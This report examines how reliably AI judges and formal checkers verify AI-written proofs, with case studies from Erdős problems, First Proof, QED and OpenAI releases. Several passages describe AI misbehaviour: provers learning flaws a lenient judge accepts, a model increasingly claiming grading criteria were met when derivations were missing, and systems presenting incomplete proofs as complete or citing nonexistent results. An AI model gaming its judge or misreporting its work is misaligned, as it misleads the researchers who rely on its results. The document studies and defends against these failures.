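The judge's errors cannot distort these scores because the judge takes no part in the final test. If it accepts a flawed proof in training, the prover may learn to repeat the flaw, but Lean will reject any test proof that contains it. In the bottom row, the smaller judge accepted 99.3% of invalid proofs by step 125, so its verdicts alone would have suggested almost complete success. When tested with Lean, the prover did worse than it had before training.

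The Lean labels also let the team measure how each judge's false accept rate changed as the prover adapted to it:

| Judge used with Lean | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model judge | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| Its yes-or-no model alone | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| Much smaller judge | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Even the best judge became noticeably less reliable, although Lean still supplied more than two-fifths of the verdicts. Lean's checks probably limited the damage, since the prover trained on the judge alone solved fewer problems. Training on the judge alone was run only once, but a second run of the combined method gave nearly the same result as the first.

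Lean's time limit also causes errors. Milikic and colleagues gave 870 timed-out proofs up to ten minutes each. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 58% of those were valid. The judge accepted four-fifths of these valid proofs, so it can restore rewards lost to a strict time limit.

Training the judge took about 740 hours of GPU time, and each training run that used it saved about 130, so the judge would save time overall only after about six runs. A team that reuses the published judge avoids the initial 740 hours, but a team with many more processors for Lean may gain little speed.

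### What to record during training

For ordinary-language proofs, the most useful record is a regular estimate of how many accepted proofs are valid. A team can keep a fixed set of problems out of training, have each saved version of the prover attempt them, and ask experts to grade a random sample of the proofs that the training judge passes. In this invented example, the experts read 50 accepted proofs each time:

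| Training step | Judge passes | Valid among 50 accepted | Valid and accepted, share of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45 | 27% |
| 200 | 50% | 40 | 40% |
| 400 | 70% | 25 | 35% |

The reward rises throughout, but the estimated share of valid proofs peaks at step 200. The fall in precision from 90% to 50% is far too large to be chance. The drop in the share of valid proofs from 40% to 35% could easily be chance with samples of this size, and experts would need to grade about 250 proofs at each step to show that it is real. They should also read some rejected proofs, or the team won't notice if the judge has begun to reject valid arguments.

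A stronger judge from another company can grade the same problems between expert readings. Its scores should not affect the reward. If the team uses them to choose which version of the prover to keep, it needs fresh problems for the final test, because the highest score will probably be partly due to luck.

The team should also save the proofs, along with the judge's verdicts, version and prompt, so that it can regrade them when it discovers a weakness in the judge. The original scores alone can hide such a weakness. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on marking schemes increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required derivation was missing. When the judge regraded suspect answers with instructions not to reward such claims, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

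Some signals can be measured without a second judge. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the model's updates rose sharply as the real accuracy collapsed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to certain answers with and without the grading criteria in its prompt. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs. Such signals take little enough computation to record at every step, but neither study tested them on proofs. They are best used to decide when experts should check the accepted proofs, since a normal reading doesn't show that those proofs are valid.

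## Judge-approved answers to open problems and what experts found

Open problems have no reference solutions, so when a judge approves a proof of one, experts have to read it to find out whether the judge was right. Between December 2025 and October 2026, several teams had experts read enough of these proofs to show how reliable the judges' approvals were. The share of approved proofs that were correct ranged from almost none to all.

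### 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, and in early December 2025 it listed 700 of them as open. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and has a built-in judge. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when people checked Aletheia's answers.

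The judge passed answers to 212 problems. Mathematicians on the team, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, first narrowed these down quickly. Specialists then studied the 27 most promising and consulted outside experts when they could not tell whether a correct result was new. The team set aside 12 of the 212 as ambiguous, some because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows:

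| Experts' finding | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question as meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The judge's precision was therefore 31.5% if any technically correct answer counts, and 6.5% if the answer must address the intended question. Its recall is unknown because the team did not grade the answers to the other 488 problems. However, the judge passed a wrong answer on at least 22% of the problems that had no correct answer, since there were at most 625 such problems (700 minus the 63 correct and 12 ambiguous ones) and it passed wrong answers to 137 of them.

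The 50 answers in the middle row are valid proofs of the wrong statements. Most of these mix-ups came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. For example, it confused additive and Dirichlet convolution. For a set of whole numbers, additive convolution counts the ways to write n as a sum of two members, and Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write n as a product of two members. If the set is all the positive whole numbers, there are six ways to write 7 as a sum (counting 1 + 6 and 6 + 1 separately) but only two as a product. The first count grows steadily with n, while the second drops back to two at every prime, so a question about whether the count tends to infinity would have opposite answers under the two readings. A judge that used the same reading as the prover would miss the error.

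In other cases the problem was misstated. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the website stated it, and the problem was not trivial. The website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts told the team that Erdős had formulated it wrongly there.

Lean would not have closed this gap, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), AlphaProof Nexus's nine Lean-checked solutions cover only seven Erdős problems, and the system unambiguously resolved four of those.

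For five of the 13 remaining answers, Aletheia had found a solution already in the literature, and for three more, the team later found an earlier solution that Aletheia appears to have rediscovered. Another three each solved one part of a problem with several parts. Only two were complete solutions that seemed to be new, and one of those followed immediately from known results. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, full or partial, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

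The paper's abstract reports 13 problems out of 700, and the introduction gives the numbers of flawed and misdirected answers. Feng and colleagues say they emphasised these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They argue that people who say AI is speeding up mathematics usually present only the successes and leave out the time spent checking the failures. Without the expert review, the same experiment could have led to a claim that an AI system had answered 30% of the open Erdős problems.

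### First Proof, February 2026

Misreading a question is easier to avoid when the person who asked it already knows the answer, as in First Proof, a series of tests in which research mathematicians pose problems they have solved but not yet published. The first round had ten problems and a one-week deadline. Anyone could take part, and the organisers didn't formally grade the answers or verify how much help the AI systems had received.

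OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted every attempt. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said that at least five of the attempts, those on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It initially thought its proof of problem 2 was also likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also reports that five of the proofs appear correct.

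These confidence estimates came from people at OpenAI, with advice from experts, so they don't show whether the model could recognise its own failures. People also helped with the proofs. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand a proof after experts commented on it, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. They also had the model exchange drafts with ChatGPT, partly to verify them. OpenAI acknowledges that this process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

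Aletheia worked on the First Proof problems without human hints. InfoQ (2026) reports that expert reviewers judged six of its ten results publishable after minor revisions, although Scientific American notes that the reviewers disagreed about one. This is a far better record than on the Erdős problems two months earlier. The First Proof problems had precise statements, and each was known to have a proof of at most five pages.

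A count of solved problems can include an invalid proof. Aletheia produced two answers to problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one as valid and the other as invalid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the second depends on the first. GPT-5.4 struggles to disprove the faulty step because counterexamples are scarce online and the model has not learned any. It is also easily distracted by an assumption that specialists in this area leave unstated. The researchers removed the second proof and wrote out the assumption to test whether their judge could find the real error.

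### First Proof, June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the second round, in which the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and, as Nature explains, have one chatbot check another's answers. Server errors prevented one harness from answering one problem, which left 39 submissions.

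Thirty specialists refereed the submissions. Two or three read each one, without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. A correct proof could not fail because of bad citations alone.

| System | Main model | Submissions | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
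|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The referees passed 17 submissions, found that 3 needed major revisions and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. One passing answer, on a random version of the heat equation, impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human solution.

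The systems seldom flagged their failures. According to the organisers, only five of the 22 unsuccessful submissions included a statement that they were incomplete, and one of those five then continued as if it contained a full solution. Three of the five came from Momus, whose controlling program had inserted disclaimers into some outputs after a technical fault, so these statements may not reflect the model's own assessment. None of the five came from ChatGPT alone. Its prompt, which OpenAI supplied, included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which does little to encourage reports of failure. The rules also required a document for every problem, so a system could report failure only in the text of its answer.

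Some of the unflagged errors would be hard for a non-specialist to find. ChatGPT presented its answer on the heat equation as complete, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that there can be exceptions, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. On a geometry problem posed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT cited a proposition that was practically the same as the statement it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such proposition. More generally, the referees found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments".

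Because three of the systems relied on the same model, the results also give some idea of how much the added checking helped. Moonshot passed on exactly the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. Both failed on a probability problem because they relied on a comparison lemma and an estimate that do not appear in the sources they cited. The referees found a counterexample to Moonshot's version of the lemma that Moonshot's own checking had missed. On the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, it passed on six and ChatGPT alone passed on four, but ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much. Two extra successes could easily be luck, and a harness does more than check proofs, so this is only weak evidence that the judging helped.

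### A judge with no known false accepts

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a much better record for a judge. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects for which they knew of no solution. QED, an open-source system, wrote 214 candidate proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a judge using the same model passed 17 of them. The experts who had proposed the projects accepted all 17. QED solved five of the projects, and the experts compared three of the results to work published in established specialist journals.

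QED's judge checks for several of the faults that the First Proof referees complained about. It receives the problem and the finished proof, but not the reasoning that produced them. Its first stage compares the theorem word by word with the original question, to catch unstated changes that make the problem easier, and checks that each cited source contains the claimed result. The second checks the argument step by step. The prover must also mark its key original steps, which makes it harder to skip them unnoticed.

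Seventeen correct verdicts in a row still leave room for error. If a share f of the proofs that the judge passes is wrong, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that 17 passed proofs are all right is (1 − f)¹⁷. This chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

At 95% confidence, up to about 16% of passed proofs could therefore be wrong. This limit may be higher, because QED solved only five projects and several of the 17 proofs probably concern the same project. If the proofs amount to only five independent tests, the limit rises to 45%.

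The figure of 0 out of 17 that An and colleagues call a false positive rate measures the judge's precision, not its false accept rate. If all 197 rejected candidates were invalid, a judge with a 10% false accept rate would have passed about 20 of them. QED's judge passed none, so its false accept rate on these candidates was almost certainly well below 10%.

We can't tell from the record how many valid proofs the judge rejected, because the comparison with experts covers only the 17 it passed. If it had rejected another 17 valid proofs, its recall would be only 50%, but its record would look just as perfect. QED returns a rejected proof to the prover with the judge's criticisms, so a wrong rejection may only lead to another round of work. But wrong rejections could also explain some of the 13 unsolved projects.

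### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

In the cases so far, experts decided whether a proof was good enough to accept. Nie and colleagues instead looked for any real mistake in 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They used a frontier model to run OSVerify, their method for finding and checking suspected errors. OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes.

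Nie and colleagues say that the main conclusions of all 11 papers still hold after revision, though the mistakes must be corrected to make the statements and proofs right. They say human experts confirmed the mistakes, but they mention confirmation by the original authors only for published papers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed.

Their account doesn't mention Lean proofs of the 11 results either. If such proofs existed, an error in a manuscript would be much less worrying, because the formal proof would still establish the theorem. OpenAI had taken that precaution with ten other results it released in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, after which the model formalised each argument in Lean.

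*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes two cases in which OSVerify reviewed proofs that had already passed other AI reviews. In one, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022, the coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof again. In the other case, 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models missed an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. These cases are good evidence that a proof can pass repeated AI reviews and still contain real errors, but weaker evidence of how OSVerify compares with other judges, because Liu helped develop it and selected the examples.

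### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

Eleven papers are few enough for experts to study each one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Liu cites this release as the source of the 11 preprints, so they are probably part of it. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The release credited the manuscripts to "OpenAI", with no human authors, and about half were unverified when they came out. Liu's summary doesn't specify how the other half were verified, which matters a lot because the check could have been by Lean, by experts or by another model.

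Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Those 17 make up 2.4% of the release, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many are wrong, because it counts only problems found in the first few days, and readers are more likely to have examined famous claims, such as one about Kakeya sets in four dimensions, than obscure ones. The 11 preprints can't provide an estimate either, because they all concern central problems and Nie and colleagues did not choose them at random.

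First Proof needed 30 specialists to check 39 submissions, none longer than 12 pages. At the same ratio, checking the roughly 360 unverified manuscripts properly would take about 280 specialists. The release gives the number of problems attempted, so readers can see that most attempts led to no manuscript, but they can't tell how many of the manuscripts are correct.

### Why the outcomes differ

The table compares the cases where experts gave a verdict on every answer put forward. It leaves out the 722 manuscripts and the first round of First Proof, which had no formal grading.

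| Case | Attempted | Put forward as solutions | Upheld by experts | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 problems | 200, plus 12 ambiguous | 63, of which 13 as meant | 31.5%, or 6.5% as meant |
| First Proof, second round | 39 submissions | 34 with no admitted gap | 17 | 50% |
| QED | 214 candidates | 17 | 17 | 100% |
| OpenAI preprints | not stated | 11 | 11, after corrections | 100%, none free of mistakes |

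QED probably succeeded partly because its judge was stricter. QED's judge passed 8% of its candidates, while Aletheia's passed answers to 30% of the Erdős problems. But the low pass rate alone doesn't prove that QED's judge was good, because a judge that passed 8% of proofs at random would have the same rate.

The choice of problems mattered at least as much. In the second round of First Proof, the systems and grading rules were the same for every problem, though each problem had its own specialist referees. On five of the problems, 15 of 19 submissions passed, compared with only 2 of 20 on the other five. All four systems, including Momus, the weakest, solved one of the problems. A success rate on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on another, particularly for Erdős problems, which range from forgotten questions with easy answers to some of the most famous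 in their fields. When Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems and required Lean proofs, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. The four other models they tested solved none.

QED and First Proof also had the advantage that the people who posed the problems were available and knew exactly what they meant. Erdős died in 1996, so Aletheia's reviewers had to work out the intended question from old papers and a website. This could account for much of the drop from 63 to 13, but not for the 137 answers that were simply wrong.

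The effect of model strength is harder to isolate. The three First Proof systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro passed on 16 of 29 submissions, compared with 1 of 10 for the one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but technical faults had corrupted some of the Gemini system's runs. A stronger model should improve the results even with the same judge, because more of its candidates are valid. Its proofs still need checking, since the OpenAI preprints came from a very strong model and all 11 contained mistakes.

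Who grades the answers affects which failures become public. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Google DeepMind's own team did most of the grading of the Erdős answers and still published an unflattering result, so companies don't always grade themselves generously. But its count of new solutions fell when outsiders checked the answers, as did OpenAI's count of correct proofs in the first round of First Proof. The second round is the only case here in which outsiders chose the problems, ran the systems and graded every answer.

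## Checking a result before reporting it

A team can check its AI-written proofs in stages before it publishes a result. Extra verdicts from cheap judges cost about a cent per proof, so the team can get them for every candidate. Expert reading and formal proof cost far more, so it makes sense to save them for the proofs that pass this first stage.

### Stricter voting

A team that already runs several judges can make them stricter at no extra cost by changing the rule that combines their verdicts. Grayzel compared such rules for three cheap judges on 1,000 olympiad proofs, of which experts passed 341:

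| Rule | Valid proofs passed, of 341 | Invalid proofs passed, of 659 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 311 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| All three must pass | 265 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |

Majority voting had the highest recall of the voting rules Grayzel tried, and unanimity had the highest precision. Unanimity suits the last check before an announcement because it removed 62 invalid proofs, though it also removed 46 valid ones. A majority vote is better at an earlier stage, when a later check will catch the invalid proofs but nobody will reconsider valid ones the judges rejected.

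Neither rule is enough when valid proofs are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 candidates were valid and the error rates stayed the same, even unanimity would pass about 67 invalid proofs and only 16 valid ones. These judges also had reference solutions, which open problems lack.

The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench, where requiring a unanimous vote raised precision from 0.786 to 0.887 but lowered recall from 0.819 to 0.585. Much of that loss came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best single judge on the 1,000 proofs but the worst on ProofBench, where it rejected many valid proofs. A unanimous vote rejects any proof that even one judge rejects, so a team should test each judge on proofs similar to the team's own before giving it a veto.

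A stricter rule is to reject a proof if any of many checks finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that this suits proofs because one real error makes a proof invalid, and a judge may notice it only once in several readings. In their best version, the judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error it finds. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad solutions, this method rejected 82% of the invalid proofs, compared with about 66% for a single check of the whole proof. It also rejected 15% of the valid proofs, up from 8%.

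Some of those extra rejections were correct. The team reviewed 20 supposedly valid proofs that GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

The rule becomes risky as the number of checks grows, because each check is another chance to reject a valid proof. Nie and colleagues tried the rule with 16 verdicts per proof and a 5% limit on false rejections. On research-level problems, neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GPT-5-mini could stay within that limit.

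### Finding errors and confirming them separately

OSVerify keeps the idea that one error is enough, but requires confirmation of the error before it rejects the proof. In the main experiments it works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and then splits each part again, unless a part is already too simple to divide.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, the model lists specific errors, with their location and the reason each might invalidate the proof. It always has the full proof in view, so it can see assumptions made elsewhere.
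3. The program merges identical suggestions.
4. A validator, which can be the same model with another prompt, examines one suggested error at a time. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times for each error.
5. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one of its errors received. The program rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold.

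For example, the model might suggest two errors in the student's argument about multiples of 3: it never says x is positive, and its last line does not follow from n·n = 3x. The validator should dismiss the first as minor and confirm the second. A vote on the whole proof would mix these two judgments.

Checking a suggested error seems easier than judging a whole proof. With GPT-OSS-120B, Nie and colleagues measured how often an item that deserved rejection got a higher rejection score than one that didn't. This happened 68% of the time for whole proofs and 90% of the time for suggested errors. The two figures are not fully comparable, because people labelled the proofs but GPT-6 Astra labelled the errors.

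The research-level test has 59 invalid and 35 valid proofs. When at most 5% of valid proofs could be wrongly rejected, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for voting. A specially trained validator raised OSVerify's figure to 62%, which still let through about 22 of the 59. Raising the limit to 10% barely helped the trained version, which suggests that the model never suggested most of the remaining errors to the validator. More votes can't fix that, though a stronger model might. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a judge's own ability.

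The 5% limit is also uncertain because there are only 35 valid proofs. It allows one false reject, and a judge that wrongly rejects one of the 35 could reject as many as 13% of valid proofs in general. A team using OSVerify on new work has to set the threshold in advance, on valid proofs from other problems. Nie and colleagues tried this with 100 Putnam solutions. On a separate set of Putnam problems, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting could meet the target only by rejecting nothing. They did not repeat this test on research problems.

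OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof on one set of competition problems, roughly half of them to confirm errors. The extra computing does not explain its advantage over voting, because when both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, voting rejected 41% of invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 86%.

### A separate judge for the final count

A judge that helped to choose or revise the proofs, or to train the prover, should not also produce the published score. The surviving proofs include some with errors the judge misses, and it will pass them again. A judge from another model family can mark the final proofs cheaply. At Grayzel's prices, 1,000 verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting would cost about $35. But if the team changes its system after seeing a low score and runs the same judge again, that judge has become part of the selection, and the next score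 needs a new judge.

A separate judge removes fewer errors if it shares blind spots with the old one. Suppose that each judge passes 10% of invalid proofs. The share that passes both depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the two judges' errors | Invalid proofs that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten judges. At that level, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies, so choosing another company's model does not guarantee independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel from seven model families did no better than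 its best single member at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and it sometimes fails to recognise a more accurate model's right answer.

A team can test whether a second judge adds anything by giving it the invalid proofs that the first judge passed and experts later caught. If the second judge also passes most of them, the new count will be little better than the old one. This test can't find an error that both judges and the experts missed.

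### An expert audit

Experts can estimate what share of the proofs are valid by reading a random sample. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes a sample of about 400.

Suppose a system submits one proof for each of 2,000 problems and the final judge accepts 400 of them, a reported success rate of 20%. Experts then read 100 of the accepted proofs and 100 of the rejected ones, both chosen at random:

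| Judge's verdict | Proofs | Read by experts | Valid among those read | Estimated valid in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 100 | 80 | 320 | 284–347 |
| Rejected | 1,600 | 100 | 3 | 48 | 16–135 |

The estimated success rate is 368 out of 2,000, or 18.4%. If the experts had read only accepted proofs, they would have found the judge's precision, 80%, but they couldn't have estimated its recall because they would have missed the valid proofs it rejected. It probably rejected 48 valid proofs, which makes its recall about 87%, but recall could be as low as 70% if it rejected 135.

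The rejected proofs are also the larger source of uncertainty, because each valid one in the sample represents 16 in the whole set. To estimate the overall success rate, the experts should therefore spend more of their readings on rejected proofs, about 126 of the 200 in this example. If they want to vouch for the accepted proofs instead, they should concentrate on those. They would have to read 59 and find nothing wrong to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the accepted proofs are valid. Sampling doesn't help a team announcing a single theorem, because its experts have to read the whole proof.

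The experts should receive accepted and rejected proofs mixed together, without the judge's verdicts. A second expert should then check every case where the first one disagrees with the judge. The second check matters most for the rejected proofs, because if the first expert wrongly passes 3% of invalid proofs, all three of the "valid" proofs in the rejected sample could be grading errors.

Such errors occur in published test sets. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, a set of 200 expert-labelled competition solutions, they relabelled five of the 42 valid solutions as invalid, and another expert confirmed the changes. One of the five concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It includes the false claim that every cut must run right across the large rectangle. A counterexample is a square with one rectangle filling its top half and two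 smaller squares side by side below. No three pieces share a corner, but the cut between the smaller squares stops halfway up.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) audited both accepted and rejected outputs. They tested translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean, which two judges compared with the originals. The judges accepted 131 translations and rejected 67, and the other 29 did not compile. An expert found 67 of a sample of 70 accepted translations faithful, and three reviewers found that 13 of the 67 rejected ones were faithful too. The audit therefore suggests that about 61% of the translations were faithful, slightly more than the 57.7% the judges accepted.

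### Checking the formal proof

A complete Lean proof removes the need to trust a judge about the argument, provided that the program accepting it checks more than whether the file compiles. This file compiles without a warning about `sorry`:

```
axiom shortcut (n x : Nat) (h : n ^ 2 = 3 * x) : 3 ∣ n

theorem three_divides (n x : Nat) (h : n ^ 2 = 3 * x) : 3 ∣ n :=
  shortcut n x h
```

The top line assumes the result, and the theorem then cites it. SafeVerify, the last check in AlphaProof Nexus, rejects such a file because `shortcut` is not one of Lean's three standard axioms.

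*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for AI systems that might tamper with the checker. The system writes its proof in one isolated container, a second container compiles the proof, and a third uses SafeVerify to check it against the team's own copy of the theorem. SafeVerify also rejects a proof that changes a definition the theorem uses, because such a change could make the theorem trivial. Adamczewski then rechecked the results of Claude Opus 4.8 with another program, Comparator, and the number of solved conjectures fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

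*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the command `apply?` report success without a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

The cost of a formal proof depends on the mathematics. In Adamczewski's tests, the conjectures about integer sequences that models solved cost $6 to $10 each on average, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Research papers can take much more work. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 121 problems in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October 2026 release and found that 22 did not yet have a full Lean proof. Their system completed proofs for three of these, one of which needed about a hundred auxiliary claims.

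### Checking the formal statement

After each Erdős problem was solved, experts on the AlphaProof Nexus team compared its Lean statement with the original question. Checking the nine solved problems takes much less work than checking all 353 attempted, and it covers the ones the team will report.

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe how the word "density" caused trouble in Erdős problems 125 and 741(i). The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the value, if there is one, that the share of the numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, this share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no natural density. A question about natural density can therefore have a different answer, or a much easier proof, than the same question about lower or upper density.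 The system first found proofs that used natural density. The team then changed the wording to lower density in problem 125 and upper density in 741(i), and the system solved both again.

Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green, the only person who could settle what the problem meant, told the team that it was about complex values. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the system proved that the counterexample works.

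Some mistakes are easier to catch automatically. For the conjectures about integer sequences, AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove test lemmas showing that the formal definition gives the right opening terms. If a sequence counts the divisors of n, for example, the definition should give 1, 2, 2 and 3 for n from 1 to 4. These lemmas catch a definition that starts at 0 by mistake, but not a misstated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence. People also reviewed the 44 conjectures the system proved and found them correctly stated.

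In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two general checks of this kind on 1,527 labelled statements. One looks for a counterexample to the Lean statement. The other tries to prove that its assumptions contradict each other, as in a theorem about numbers that are both below 3 and above 5, which is true only because no such numbers exist. The checks flagged 47 statements, all but two correctly, but found only about 5% of the unfaithful ones. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

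A judge can find more of these because it can read the original wording. In Chen and colleagues' system, a model checks whether the Lean version keeps the original's domains, assumptions, order of quantifiers and conclusion, and it also reads any new definitions. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) also describes an indirect method, in which one model translates the Lean statement back into words without seeing the original, and a judge compares the result with the original. This should make it harder for the judge to read the intended meaning into the Lean code, although the translation can add its own errors.

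Judges of formal statements raise many false alarms:

| Study | Judge | Flagged statements that had the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, graduate-level statements | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 of 78 |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 92 benchmark problems | GPT-5.2 | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues, translations by their own system | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 of 67 |
| Zhang and colleagues, translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.2 | 4 of 54 |

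People labeled the first three results, while two newer models reviewed the flags for the last. The last two rows suggest that the figures vary so much because fewer translations have errors as translation improves, while an old judge keeps raising false alarms at about the same rate. The judge in the second row did find 91% of the faults.

A team about to publish can tolerate these false alarms, because an expert can check each one by reading a short statement once, whereas a missed error can mean claiming the wrong theorem. The judge's approval is more useful than its objections, at least in Zhang's audit, where 67 of 70 approved translations were faithful. But misformalized statements are often easier to prove, so a prover that searches for easy statements can favor them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe Erdős problem 124, which the AI system Aristotle solved in a weaker form than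 Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof, so a surprisingly short solution to an old problem is a reason to reread the statement.

Mistakes in formal statements can also make a system look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 benchmark statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of them. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

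An approved statement can later change meaning even if its text stays the same. In an example from Che and colleagues, someone edits the definition of a function that several theorems use. Every proof still compiles and the theorems look the same, but some of them now mean something different. Their tool records each approved statement together with the definitions it depends on, and calls for a new review when any of them changes. In 344 runs with an AI agent editing the files, the tool never accepted a proof that still contained `sorry` or a change to a locked statement.

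### What to report

Readers can judge a claimed success rate, or a claimed solution to an open problem, only if they know how the team arrived at it. A report should state:

- how many problems the system attempted and how many candidates it wrote for each. As Adamczewski notes, readers can't work out a success rate or the average cost of a solution without the number attempted.
- which judge the team used, including the model version, the full prompt, the rule for combining verdicts, and whether the judge had a reference solution or took part in selection or training.
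- the judge's false accept and false reject rates on this system's final proofs, with intervals and the number of proofs behind them. Rates from another model's proofs should carry a clear label.
- who graded the proofs, whether they worked for the developer, whether they knew the judge's verdicts, and how many accepted and rejected proofs they read.
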